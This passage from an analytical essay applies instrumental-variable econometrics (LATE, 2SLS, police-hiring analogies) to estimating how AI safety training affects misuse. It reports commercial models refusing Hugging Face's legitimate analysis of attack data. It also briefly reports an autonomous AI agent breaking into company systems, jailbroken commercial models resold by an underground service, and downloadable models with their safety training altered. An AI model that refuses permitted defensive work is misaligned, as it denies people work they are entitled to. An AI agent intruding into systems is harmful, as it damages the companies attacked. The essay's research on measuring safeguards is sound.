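The second factor is the fulfilment rate. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park et al., 2026) provides the labels needed to calculate one. Annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, sent them to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with external filters off, and judged each prompt and each response separately. The 618 harmful prompts produced 37 harmful responses. If a harmful response to a harmful prompt counts as fulfilment, the rate is 6%. Another 9 harmful responses came from harmless prompts. One of these prompts mentioned that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and GPT-4 described how it crushes fingers. Those 9 responses aren't misuse, because nobody tried to obtain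 them, but a study that labelled only responses would have counted them as misuse.

Separate totals for requests and responses aren't enough to calculate a fulfilment rate. Hu and colleagues also took 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection, and generated new responses with GPT-5. Human annotators had labelled 746 of the prompts toxic, and AI graders found 75 of the responses toxic. Dividing 75 by 746 would not give the fulfilment rate, because some of the toxic responses may have followed harmless prompts.

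Safety training is meant to make a model fulfil a smaller share of harmful requests, but it can also change how many it receives. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests per 100,000 conversations and fulfils 10% of them, which makes 100 misuses. Training reduces the fulfilment rate to 6%. If the number of requests stays the same, misuses fall to 60. If refused users rephrase and try again, so that requests rise to 1,200, misuses fall only to 72. If some users give up and requests fall to 800, misuses fall to 48. An audit with fixed prompts would find the same 40% reduction in the fulfilment rate in all three cases. Training causes the change in requests, so an estimate of *b* should include it.

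Safety training can raise the fulfilment rate seen in real use even when it makes the model stricter with everyone. Suppose casual users make 900 requests and succeed 5% of the time, while skilled users make 100 and succeed 55% of the time. That gives 45 + 55 = 100 misuses from 1,000 requests, a fulfilment rate of 10%. Training then lowers the success rates to 2% and 50%, and most casual users stop trying. Casual users now make only 200 requests, while skilled users still make 100. Misuse falls to 4 + 50 = 54, but the fulfilment rate rises to 18% because there are only 300 requests. A researcher therefore needs the number of requests as well as the fulfilment rate, plus a fixed-prompt audit to show whether the model itself changed.

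The choice of denominator also matters. Hu and colleagues simulated several ways of placing a filter around the model. A filter on inputs let 16 harmful responses through, and a filter on responses let 30 through. These are 1.28% and 2.40% of all 1,250 prompts, but 2.55% and 2.65% of the responses that users would have seen. The second pair of rates is almost equal because the input filter blocked half of all the traffic. Dividing by everything that users submitted prevents a safeguard from looking better or worse just because it shrank the denominator.

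### Harmful outputs and harm in the world

Harmful outputs do not always lead to harm, and harm can still occur when a model refuses to produce them. In February 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. The refusal would count as a success in any dataset of outputs, though the wider operations had evidently been running without the help ChatGPT refused to give.

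Other outputs contribute to harm on a very different scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a criminal who had used the company's model Claude broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A dataset could record this as one operation or as thousands of separate outputs, and neither number would be comparable with a count of sexualised pictures. Researchers should therefore estimate the effect on each category of harm separately. Estimating the effect on fraud losses or break-ins, rather than on outputs, requires data from outside the developer, which rarely show which crimes involved AI.

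### How detection can reverse the result

Recorded misuse is true misuse multiplied by the detection rate, the share of cases that somebody finds and records. Suppose true misuse falls from 100 cases to 80 while detection rises from 30% to 45%. Recorded misuse then rises from 30 cases to 36.

Now suppose that a lottery caused both changes. It selected some developers at random and required them to add 2 units of safety training and to monitor their traffic more closely. The true effect is 20 fewer cases for 2 more units, or −10 per unit. A researcher who has only recorded cases divides +6 by 2 and gets +3. No instrument could be more random than a lottery, but this one affects recorded misuse by a second route, so it fails the exclusion restriction. The estimate has two parts:

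(0.30 × −20)/2 + (80 × 0.15)/2 = −3 + 6 = +3

The change in recorded misuse has two parts. The first is the real fall in misuse, which shows up at only 30% of its size because developers originally found only 30% of cases. The second is the increase in recorded cases from better detection of the misuse that remains. Laws that require AI companies to report incidents could also increase recorded cases.

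If detection had stayed at 30%, recorded cases would have fallen from 30 to 24. The estimate would be −3 per unit, still far from −10, but the percentage fall of 20% would be correct. A researcher can therefore trust percentage changes when the detection rate is constant, even without knowing the rate. If recorded misuse falls while detection improves, true misuse must have fallen by a larger percentage. In the example, a rise in detection from 30% to anything above 37.5% would make the fall look like an increase.

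Training can also lower the share of misuse that is detected, because users who meet more refusals may disguise their requests. Estimates based on recorded misuse would then exaggerate the benefit of training.

Reports of child sexual abuse material illustrate how much a total can depend on detection and counting rules. US companies send these reports to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI sent 947 in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. In WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), the company attributed the increase to greater capacity to review reports, new features for uploading images, and more users. In August 2025, the head of ChatGPT said weekly users had quadrupled in a year. On that figure, reports per user rose about 20-fold, which would be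 due to the other causes, including any real growth in abuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026 but gives no measure of use. OpenAI reports uploads and requests, including ones its models refused, so the total isn't a count of harmful outputs. It can also include the same user or picture more than once.

The national totals are even further from a count of misuse. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned pictures from the public web before training models on them, so these reports didn't involve users' requests to a model. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 of them and retracted the other 99.60% as false positives. Of the reports that didn't come from Amazon, just over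 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, which is the category closest to misuse and less than half a percent of the 2025 total. More than 133,000 didn't contain enough information to show how anyone had used AI.

Detection also depends on who reviews the material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted the reports had marked just over 11,000.

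### The available data

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes the shortage of evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as a key challenge for policymakers. It also notes that developers vary widely in how much they share. The existing sources differ most in their denominators.

| Source | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
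| Developers' threat reports | Selected investigations | None |
| Bans and reports to authorities | Enforcement actions | Usually none published |
| Incident databases | Events that became public | None |
| Public conversation collections | Labelled requests and answers | Conversations collected |
| Fixed-prompt audits | Harmful answers to test prompts | Prompts tested |
| Samples of a developer's traffic | Labelled requests and answers | Conversations sampled |

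Threat reports give the most detail about misuse but are the least suitable source for estimating its rate. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", but the most notable and novel it has found. It found them through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. It strengthened its safeguards after each case, so the cases changed later safety work. Only one case, which involved illicit copying, concerned its Fable or Mythos models. Better safeguards might explain this, but nobody can tell without knowing how many people used each model. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but counting accounts is a poor substitute for counting people or outputs. One attacker in the September report worked for about three weeks through an AI access key stolen from a victim, and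 account records would have attributed that activity to the victim.

Incident databases depend on publicity. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and found 68 unsafe conversations with usable documentation. It attributed 15% of failures to intentional abuse, or about 10 conversations from all chatbots over several years. By contrast, a single entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, covers about 3 million images. The entry's AI-generated summary describes all of them as non-consensual, although the 3 million estimate also included pictures of invented people.

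Researchers can use public conversations to measure both what people request and whether the chatbot fulfils it. WildChat contains chatbot conversations that users agreed to let researchers publish. A classifier called WildGuard can label whether each request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind, but notes that it doesn't represent ChatGPT's users and contains a large share of heavy users. People planning a serious crime would presumably avoid WildChat.

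Audits with fixed prompts avoid the detection problem because the auditor knows every request, but they don't measure how often people make such requests. If auditors repeat the prompts long enough, developers may train on them, and the jailbreaks among them go out of date. Auditors also have to know which model they are testing. In the door-in-the-face study, eight of the nine model names could point to a new version later, so a repeat of the test would measure whichever version the provider was running by then. Repeated tests of this kind are useful for tracking a service over time if the auditor can find out what changed and when.

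### When users go elsewhere

A person refused by one model can try another. Because of this displacement, misuse of one developer's models can fall while total misuse hardly changes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the users wanted to run an automated version of this work on the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that it and Anthropic had caught one of the same actors, so adding the two companies' cases would count that actor twice. These examples show that some attackers use several models, but not that refusals caused them to switch.

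*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts a better-documented switch by a legitimate user. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands, so it finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face is unusually well equipped to do this, but others can download models whose safety training someone has already altered. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites an audit that found over 8,600 such models, with tens of millions of downloads between them. Download counts don't measure how many people use these models or how many misuse them, and nobody records what people do with them at home.

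Some misuse that appears to have moved away from large developers' models still relies on them. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service, was advertised as an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

Displacement can distort an estimate even when a researcher counts every case of misuse. Suppose a law requires developer A to add safety training and exempts developer B. Misuse of A's models falls by 20 cases, but 15 of those cases move to B's models. Comparing A with B then gives an estimated reduction of 35 cases, although misuse of A's models fell by only 20 and total misuse by only 5. If the 15 cases had instead moved to models that users run on their own computers, comparing A with B would give the correct estimate for A. However, recorded misuse across both companies would fall by 20, while total misuse would still fall by only 5. A researcher therefore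 has to state whether the outcome is misuse of one developer's models or of all models, and should check whether harmful requests to exempt developers rise when other developers become stricter.

### A dataset that would work

A usable dataset would have one row for each combination of developer, model version, week and category of harm. An invented row might cover fraud on developer A's version 3.2 in the first week of May. It would record 5 million conversations and an estimated 2,000 harmful requests, of which 120 were fulfilled. The fulfilment rate is then 6%, and the misuse rate is 2.4 fulfilled requests per 100,000 conversations. The row would also include an audit in which the model refused 84 of 100 fixed prompts with filters off and 93 with filters on. Each row should also give the dates of any changes to filters, bans and access rules, since developers often change these without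 changing the model version.

To keep detection constant, the developer should estimate requests and fulfilment from a random sample of all conversations, using the same labelling method every week. Counting only the cases its monitoring flags would bring the detection problem back. But misuse is rare, so the sample would have to be large. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real inputs from two days of use, automatic graders judged that about 0.08% of the responses that got past the filters were harmful. A researcher would need to label roughly 440,000 conversations before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one fifth from that level, at the usual 5% significance threshold. A labeller that wrongly flagged one safe conversation in a thousand would produce more false cases than there were real ones. Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily,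 and giving them less weight in the totals, would reduce the work. People would still need to check some of the labels, however, and at Microsoft, privacy and legal rules prevented anyone from reading the replayed conversations.

Outside evaluators who work inside the developers could supply part of this. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have access like that of employees, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. GovAI researchers argue that such arrangements are well suited to assessing risks that depend on a company's internal systems. Embedded evaluators could run the fixed prompts with filters off, record when each safeguard changed, and check that the labelling method stayed the same. Counting requests and fulfilled requests would be harder, because the evaluators would need permission to run a labeller over private conversations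 and to publish weekly totals, which companies may regard as confidential. Both companies also kept some right to redact what evaluators publish. Even with full cooperation, the dataset would start in late 2026 and cover two developers, with no comparable figures for the models that users might turn to after a refusal.

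## What an instrument must satisfy and whose effect it estimates

Even with a complete dataset, dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives the effect of safety training only under assumptions that the data can't fully confirm. In the two-equation model, the effect of training, *b*, is also the same for every developer. But a unit of training probably prevents a different amount of misuse at a developer that has done little training than at one that has done a lot, and an instrument may change the amount of training at only one of them. In the 1990s, the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens worked out what the method estimates when effects differ in this way.

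### The four assumptions

Angrist and Imbens used potential outcomes, which describe what would happen to the same developer under different circumstances. Let *Z* be 1 if a rule on safety training applies to a developer and 0 if it doesn't. *S*(1) is the safety effort the developer would apply under the rule, and *S*(0) is what it would apply without it. *M*(*z*, *s*) is its misuse rate with exposure *z* and effort *s*. Each developer has all of these values, but a researcher observes only one *S* and one *M*. A review of the two economists' work, Girard and Guyonvarch (2024), in *Bridging Methodologies*, sets out four assumptions:

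- Relevance: the rule changes safety effort on average, so the average of *S*(1) − *S*(0) isn't zero.
- Independence: exposure is as good as random, so *Z* is unrelated to *S*(0), *S*(1) and every *M*(*z*, *s*).
- Exclusion: the rule affects misuse only through safety effort, so *M*(1, *s*) = *M*(0, *s*) for every level *s*.
- Monotonicity: the rule moves no developer the wrong way, so *S*(1) ≥ *S*(0) for all of them.

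The notation also requires the assumption that misuse of one developer's models doesn't depend on whether the rule applies to another developer. This assumption fails if the rule causes users to move to an exempt competitor.

As in the two-equation model, researchers can directly test only relevance. They can check independence in part by comparing exposed and exempt developers' size, products and past misuse, but the two groups may still differ in something nobody measured. Exclusion and monotonicity concern values that nobody observes. For example, testing exclusion directly would require observing a developer's misuse both with and without the rule while its training stayed the same.

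A researcher with two rules to use as instruments can estimate the effect of training from each and compare the results, which economists call an overidentification test. But Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, warns that passing the test doesn't validate the instruments. If both rules also lead developers to ban more accounts, the two estimates may agree and both be wrong. The estimates can also disagree when both instruments are valid, because the rules may have changed training at different developers.

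### Why random assignment does not guarantee exclusion

The best-known random instrument is the American draft lottery of the Vietnam era, which gave each date of birth a number that set the order of conscription. Angrist used it in 1990 to estimate how military service affected men's later earnings. Chance alone decided who got a low number, so independence holds. But random assignment doesn't by itself make an instrument valid, as *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994), which introduced the local average treatment effect, notes. Some men with low numbers may have stayed in education to obtain a deferment, and the extra education could have changed their earnings even if they never served.

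The earlier lottery that also increased monitoring failed for the same reason. Another lottery might cause only 20 of every 100 chosen developers to retrain their models. If all the chosen developers also tighten their identity checks on new accounts, and this prevents 0.5 misuses per 100,000 conversations, the lottery still gives a correct estimate of its total effect on misuse. But a researcher who divides that total by the first stage of 0.2 also divides the 0.5 from the identity checks, and so overstates the reduction from retraining by 2.5 misuses per 100,000 conversations. When an instrument causes few developers to retrain, even a small side effect can produce a large error.

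Deaton separates two properties that researchers often confuse. An instrument is "external" if nothing in the system under study causes it, and "exogenous" if it is also unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. Studies of whether foreign aid helps economies grow have often used an indicator for Egypt as an instrument, because Egypt receives a lot of American aid as a result of the Camp David accords. Egypt's growth didn't cause the accords, so the indicator is external. But Egypt differs from other countries in many ways that affect growth, so the indicator isn't exogenous. An indicator for developers based in Europe, used as an instrument for safety training, would have the same flaw.

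### Two-stage least squares

In this invented example, a rule applies to only some developers. The researcher measures safety effort by the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful prompts with filters off, and misuse by harmful outputs per 100,000 conversations.

| | Exposed developers | Exempt developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before | 70% | 75% | |
| Refusal rate after | 85% | 80% | |
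| Change in percentage points | +15 | +5 | +10 |
| Misuse before | 20 | 16 | |
| Misuse after | 14 | 13 | |
| Change in misuse | −6 | −3 | −3 |

Comparing how much each group changed after the rule removes the lasting differences between them. Exposed developers raised their refusals by 10 points more than the others, and their misuse fell by 3 more per 100,000 conversations. Dividing −3 by 10 gives −0.3, so each extra point of refusals prevents 0.3 misuses per 100,000 conversations. Comparing only the levels after the rule would instead suggest that safety training causes misuse, because exposed developers refuse 5 points more and have 1 more misuse per 100,000. The estimate requires that, without the rule, both groups' refusals and misuse would have changed by the same average amounts. It also requires exclusion, meaning that the rule affects misuse only through training. If the rule also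 led to account bans that prevented 1 of the 3 misuses, the effect of training was only −0.2 per point.

Two-stage least squares (2SLS) gives the same answer through two regressions. In the first stage, the researcher regresses each developer's change in refusals on whether the rule applied to it:

predicted change in refusals = 5 + 10*Z*

The prediction is 15 points for every exposed developer and 5 for every exempt one. In the second stage, the researcher regresses the change in misuse on this prediction instead of on the actual change:

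predicted change in misuse = −1.5 − 0.3 × predicted change in refusals

Replacing each developer's actual increase in refusals with the predicted increase removes the endogeneity. One exposed developer may have raised its refusals by 25 points because its misuse was surging, and another by only 5 because it was rushing a product release. The second stage uses 15 for both, so the surge and the rush don't affect the estimate as long as such events were equally common among exempt developers.

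With many months of data, the researcher would put developer fixed effects, an effect for each month, and any controls into both regressions:

effort = developer effect + month effect + *π* × exposure + controls + residual

misuse = developer effect + month effect + *β* × predicted effort + controls + residual

Here *π* is the first stage and *β* is the effect of interest, and the other coefficients can differ between the two equations. Both equations must include the same controls. The second equation's residual includes the gap between actual and predicted effort, and a control is guaranteed to be uncorrelated with that gap only if it is in the first stage. Controls should also describe developers as they were before the rule. Controlling for account bans would not fix a violation of the exclusion restriction, because developers ban more accounts when misuse rises, so bans are endogenous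 too. Running the second regression by hand gives the right slope but the wrong standard errors, because it calculates the residuals from predicted instead of actual effort. Statistical software for 2SLS corrects this.

### The local average treatment effect

If effects differ between developers, it matters which ones produced the −0.3. This is easiest to work out when the treatment is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether a developer retrains its model before a release. Developers then fall into four types according to what they would do with and without the rule. The shares and effects in this table are invented.

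| Type | Retrains without the rule | Retrains with the rule | Share of developers | Effect of retraining on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | Yes | Yes | 50% | −2 |
| Complier | No | Yes | 30% | −8 |
| Never-taker | No | No | 20% | −4 |
| Defier | Yes | No | 0% | none to average |

Always-takers and never-takers do the same thing either way, so under the exclusion restriction the rule leaves their misuse unchanged. Any difference in average misuse between exposed and exempt developers therefore comes from the other two types:

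reduced form = share of compliers × effect on compliers − share of defiers × effect on defiers

Monotonicity means that there are no defiers, so the second term disappears. The reduced form is then 0.3 × −8 = −2.4. The first stage is 0.3, because the rule raises the share of developers that retrain from 50% to 80%. Dividing gives −8, the average effect on compliers. This is Imbens and Angrist's theorem, which in the notation above is

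[average *M* if *Z* = 1 − average *M* if *Z* = 0] / [average *S* if *Z* = 1 − average *S* if *Z* = 0] = average effect among developers with *S*(1) > *S*(0)

Imbens and Angrist called the right side the local average treatment effect (LATE). It can differ greatly from the average effect for all developers, which is −4.2 in the table. In the draft lottery, the LATE is the effect of service on men who would have served with a low number but not with a high one. Men who would have volunteered anyway and men the army would have rejected on medical grounds don't contribute to it. Imbens and Angrist compare this with fixed effects, where only units whose treatment changes over time provide information about its effect.

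A researcher cannot identify individual compliers, because no one observes the same developer both with and without the rule at the same time. The researcher can still estimate the compliers' share of all developers, which equals the first stage, and their characteristics. For example, if the rule raises retraining by 45 percentage points among small developers and by 30 among all developers, small developers are 1.5 times as common among compliers as among all developers.

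### Treatments that come in amounts

Refusal rates can take many values, so a developer isn't simply treated or untreated. Angrist and Imbens extended the theorem to such treatments in 1995, using years of schooling as their example. Girard and Guyonvarch explain that 2SLS estimates a weighted average of the effects of each one-unit step in the treatment. The weight on a step is proportional to the share of developers that the instrument moves across that step.

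In the refusal example, the exposed developers would have averaged 75% without the rule. Suppose half of them would have been laggards at 60% and half leaders at 90%, and the rule required 80%. The laggards rise by 20 points and the leaders don't move, so the average rise is 10. If each point from 60% to 70% prevents 0.4 misuses per 100,000, and each point from 70% to 80% prevents 0.2, the laggards' misuse falls by 4 + 2 = 6. The leaders' misuse doesn't change, so the average fall is 3, and dividing by the average rise of 10 again gives an estimate of −0.3 per point. This estimate weights every step between 60% and 80% equally and gives no weight to steps above 80%, so it provides no evidence about what more training would do at the leaders. It might reduce misuse less there, if the only users still getting through are skilled and persistent, or more, if the leaders' models are the most useful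 to criminals.

When exposure is random, researchers can estimate the weights by comparing the distributions of refusal rates among exposed and exempt developers. Angrist and Imbens did this for laws that kept American boys in school longer. They found larger weights on the steps from 12 to 16 years of schooling for men born in the 1930s than for men born in the 1920s. They suggested that this difference might explain why the estimated return to schooling was higher for the younger men, since the final year of college tends to raise earnings more than a year of high school does.

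A researcher who treats an amount as a yes-or-no variable will usually overstate its effect. Suppose the dataset records only whether a developer refuses at least 70% of harmful prompts. The rule causes half of the exposed developers to reach 70%, so the first stage is 0.5, and dividing the rule's effect of −3 by 0.5 gives −6 as the effect of reaching 70%. But −6 is the effect of the whole rise from 60% to 80%. A release indicator would cause the same error if the rule also made the rounds of training larger.

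### When a rule moves developers in opposite directions

A rule on safety training usually requires companies to file reports. A large company can hire people to write them, but a small one may have to take staff off safety training to do it. A small company that does this is a defier, because the rule lowers its refusal rate.

Suppose that 60% of exposed developers raise refusals by 20 points because of a rule, 20% lower them by 10 points, and the rest don't change. The first stage is 12 − 2 = 10 points, the same as before, so it gives no warning. If each point prevents 0.2 misuses everywhere, the estimate is correct, because monotonicity matters only when effects differ. But small companies may have fewer other safeguards, so that each point prevents 0.6 misuses there. The reduced form is then

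0.6 × 20 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (−10) × (−0.6) = −2.4 + 1.2 = −1.2

and the estimate is −0.12 per point, weaker than the effect at either kind of company. If each point prevented more than 1.2 misuses at the small companies, the estimate would be positive, even though training reduced misuse everywhere.

When a treatment comes in amounts, researchers can check one consequence of monotonicity. If exposure is random, the share of exposed developers that reach any given refusal rate should be at least as large as the share of exempt developers that do. A clear exception would show that exposure isn't random or that monotonicity fails. Passing the check is only weak evidence for monotonicity, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If the rule raises one developer's refusal rate from 70% to 80% and lowers another's from 80% to 70%, the distribution of refusal rates doesn't change.

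Imbens and Angrist describe another way monotonicity can fail, in which applicants to a social programme are randomly assigned to one of two officials. One official accepts more people overall, but probably not everyone the stricter official would have accepted, because they weigh the criteria differently. A regulator that randomly assigned developers to auditors would create the same problem. An auditor who demanded more training on average might still be more lenient about fraud.

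### Controls and the LATE interpretation

Independence is often more believable among similar developers than across all of them, so most studies would need controls. But with ordinary controls, 2SLS may no longer estimate a LATE. Controls are "saturated" when there is a separate indicator for every combination of their values. Citing a 2022 paper by Christine Blandhol and co-authors, Girard and Guyonvarch report that without saturated controls or further assumptions about how the controls work, 2SLS mixes in effects on always-takers and never-takers and gives some of them negative weight.

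Suppose there are equal numbers of small, medium and large developers, and a rule covers 10% of the small ones, 20% of the medium ones and 90% of the large ones. A researcher controls for size with a straight line, coding the sizes as 1, 2 and 3. The best-fitting line predicts coverage of 0%, 40% and 80%. Actual coverage is therefore 20 points below the prediction for medium developers and 10 points above it for small and large ones. As a result, 2SLS partly compares medium developers with the rest, and medium-sized always-takers get a negative weight even though the rule never changed what they did.

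Separate indicators for the three sizes would solve this, but combining them with four kinds of product and two regions makes 24 groups, each of which needs both exposed and exempt developers. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so most groups would be empty or contain just one developer. Giving every combination its own indicator, called saturation, also causes trouble in larger datasets. Boot and Nibbering (2024), in *Inference on LATEs with covariates*, explain that it creates many indicators and as many instruments, which are often weak and severely bias 2SLS. They derive tests and confidence intervals that remain valid despite this. Developer and month fixed effects are controls too, and they aren't saturated, because a separate indicator for every developer in every month would leave nothing to compare.

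### The dispute over local effects

Deaton wrote that he finds it "hard to make any sense of" the LATE. In his hypothetical example, the World Bank wants to know whether railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. Its instrument is whether the government has put a city in a special infrastructure zone. The result is the average effect in cities that built a station because of the designation. It is not the average effect for all cities or for the designated ones, and the Bank may have no interest in it. Deaton objects that researchers normally choose a question and then find a method to answer it, whereas here the choice of instrument determines the question. Stations probably reduce poverty in some places and not in others, and Deaton thinks the proper subject of research is why the effect varies, which an average conceals.

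In *Comparing IV With Structural Models*, Heckman and Urzua (2010) start from Jakob Marschak's maxim that researchers should choose the method that answers a well-posed economic question with the fewest assumptions. They argue that instrumental variables often fail to answer such a question when people have more than two options. Their lecture slides, *Comparing IV With Explicitly Formulated Economic Structural Models* (2021), discuss the GED, an American certificate for people who haven't finished high school. Making the GED easier attracts some people who would otherwise have no qualification, and who may gain from it, but also some who would otherwise have graduated, and who may lose. Using this change as an instrument gives only the net effect, which could be zero.

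Developers also have more than two options. A subsidy for safety training might lead 20 developers that had no safeguards to start training, which prevents 6 misuses per 100,000 at each. It might also lead 10 others to replace good filters with training, which adds 12 at each. The total is −120 + 120 = 0. A regulator who concluded that training was useless would be wrong about the 20 developers with no other safeguard. Heckman and Urzua would separate the two groups with a structural model, which describes how developers choose between the options and what follows from each choice. In their main example, this requires a separate influence on each option, strong enough that almost nobody chooses it. They point out that a key assumption of the structural approach is testable, but it would be hard to satisfy with a handful of developers and one or two rules.

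In *Better LATE Than Nothing*, Imbens (2009) replied to earlier versions of both papers. He accepts that the LATE is often not what researchers set out to estimate, but argues that it may be the most they can estimate credibly. In the draft example, the army never took men in poor health, so there is no evidence of what service would have done to their earnings, and any estimate for them has to come from a model's assumptions. Imbens would therefore report the local effect on its own, then any estimate for the whole population along with the extra assumptions it needs. Deaton clarified some points in the 2010 version of his paper but stood by his argument.

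Imbens also cites a test of the older, model-based methods. In 1986 Robert LaLonde checked whether standard econometric models could use non-experimental data to reproduce the result of a randomised experiment on a job-training programme. They couldn't do so reliably. This is good evidence against trusting such models unchecked, although later researchers have disputed whether newer methods do better, and the test concerned wages rather than anything like misuse.

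How useful a local estimate is to a regulator depends on which developers' refusal rates a new requirement would change. The earlier rule raised laggards' refusal rates from 60% to 80%. If the regulator is deciding whether to extend it to exempt developers that also refuse about 60%, those developers resemble the compliers, and the estimate of −0.3 per point implies 6 fewer misuses per 100,000 at each. Deaton's objection has little force here, because the instrument happens to estimate the effect the regulator needs to know. The prediction could still be wrong if the exempt developers have different users or products.

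If the regulator instead wants to require 95% from everyone, Deaton has the stronger case. Applying −0.3 to leaders at 90% predicts 1.5 fewer misuses per 100,000. If each point above 90% prevents only 0.05, the benefit would be 0.25, a sixth of the prediction, and might not justify the harmless requests that models would refuse as a result. The regulator couldn't learn this from the original estimate. It would need to know why training works, for example how many users give up after a refusal and how many keep rephrasing until they succeed.

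Several local estimates would help more than one. Imbens gives the example of California deciding whether to reduce class sizes, with studies available from Tennessee, Israel and Connecticut. None of them measures the effect in California, but each should change what the state expects. Likewise, one rule might change training at small laggards while another changes it at large companies that already train heavily, and a difference between the two estimates would indicate how the effect varies. A regulator could also test a structural model by checking whether it reproduces the −0.3 for laggards. If it doesn't, the regulator shouldn't use it for the leaders either. A model that passes has still been checked only for refusal rates between 60% and 80%.

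## How economists separated the effect of police from the response to crime

Cities hire police when crime rises, much as AI developers add safeguards when misuse rises, so a simple comparison is biased in the same way in both cases. *Using Electoral Cycles in Police Hiring* (Levitt, 1997) gives the example of Detroit, which had twice as many police per resident as Omaha and more than four times as much violent crime, though this doesn't show that the police caused the difference. Of 22 earlier studies that compared police numbers with crime across cities, 18 found either no relationship or more crime where there were more police. Economists have since tried several instruments for police numbers, and researchers studying AI misuse can learn as much from their mistakes as from their estimates.

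### Elections and police hiring

Levitt's instrument was the timing of elections for mayor and state governor. Mayors control city police forces and want to look tough on crime before an election. Governors have less direct control, but states give cities a lot of money. A crime wave doesn't change the date of an election, so reverse causation isn't a problem for the instrument.

In 59 large American cities between 1970 and 1992, the number of officers per resident grew by an average of 2.1% in years with an election for governor, 2.0% in years with an election for mayor, and 0.0% in other years. In the first stage, which controls for the year, the city and local conditions, an election for mayor added 1.2 percentage points to police growth and one for governor added 2.4. In the reduced form, crime was just under 1% lower than expected over the election year and the year after. Levitt included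 the second year because new officers may take time to deter criminals, and because an arrest can prevent crimes for as long as the offender is in prison.

Economists usually express the effect of police as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime caused by 1% more police. Comparing cities gave an elasticity of +0.28 for violent crime, which would mean that police increased crime if the relationship were causal. Comparing year-to-year changes within cities gave −0.27. Using elections as the instrument gave −1.39, which means that 10% more police would reduce violent crime by about 14%. The estimate for property crime was −0.38, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

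Elections would violate the exclusion restriction if politicians also spent more on welfare and schools before a vote, or if the local economy improved at the same time, so Levitt controlled for both kinds of spending and for unemployment. He also found no election cycle in the spending. An overidentification test didn't reject the basic instruments, but it did reject versions that let the effect of elections on hiring vary by region or city size. Levitt traced these rejections largely to the smallest cities.

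Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) noted in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* that elections may also affect how hard the police work, how crimes get reported, and how judges and prosecutors behave. These controls don't cover those effects. If a police force recorded fewer crimes before an election, the data would look the same as if it had prevented them.

### The weighting error

Levitt estimated the effects on several kinds of crime together. Murder is rare, so its rate varies widely from year to year. The standard deviation of its annual growth was 26%, compared with 10% for larceny. A joint estimate should therefore give murder less weight than more stable crimes, but an error in Levitt's computer program gave it more.

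The economist Justin McCrary published the correction in 2002 and later included it in a seminar memo, *Are Big Cities More Dangerous?* (McCrary, 2019). The correction hardly changed the estimated elasticity of murder, which went from −3.05 to −3.03, but it more than doubled the standard error. The 95% confidence interval widened from about −4.8 to −1.3 before the correction to about −7 to +1 after it. The estimate for violent crime as a whole shrank from −1.39 to −0.79, with a corrected interval of −2.0 to 0.4, and the estimate for property crime shrank to zero. None of the corrected estimates was distinguishable from zero or from the result of a plain regression.

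McCrary also re-collected the mayoral election dates and found that Levitt's differed substantially from his in 33 of the 59 cities. The new dates predicted police hiring slightly better but made the estimates less precise. Elections affect hiring, but they explain only about 2% of the variation in police growth, which is too little to estimate the effect of police on crime.

McCrary found the error because Levitt had shared his data and program. The published results also contained a clue, because the crimes with the largest standard errors in the plain regressions had the smallest ones in the instrumental-variable estimates, when the order should have been almost the same. A study of AI misuse might rely on private conversations that the developer can't release. Outsiders would then have only clues of this kind, unless someone with access to the data could rerun the analysis.

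In a reply published the same year, Levitt proposed a different instrument, the number of firefighters. A city with more money or stronger unions may hire more of both firefighters and police, but firefighters themselves should have little effect on crime. But a richer city may also spend more on street lighting or youth programmes, which could reduce crime too. Firefighter hiring also predicts police growth only weakly, even in data that run to 2008.

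The equivalent for AI would be a developer's hiring in a department unrelated to misuse, such as payroll. A company that has just raised money may hire more payroll and safety staff. But it may also buy more computing power and offer its model free to millions of new users, so this instrument would probably violate the exclusion restriction more seriously than the number of firefighters does.

### Police guards in Buenos Aires

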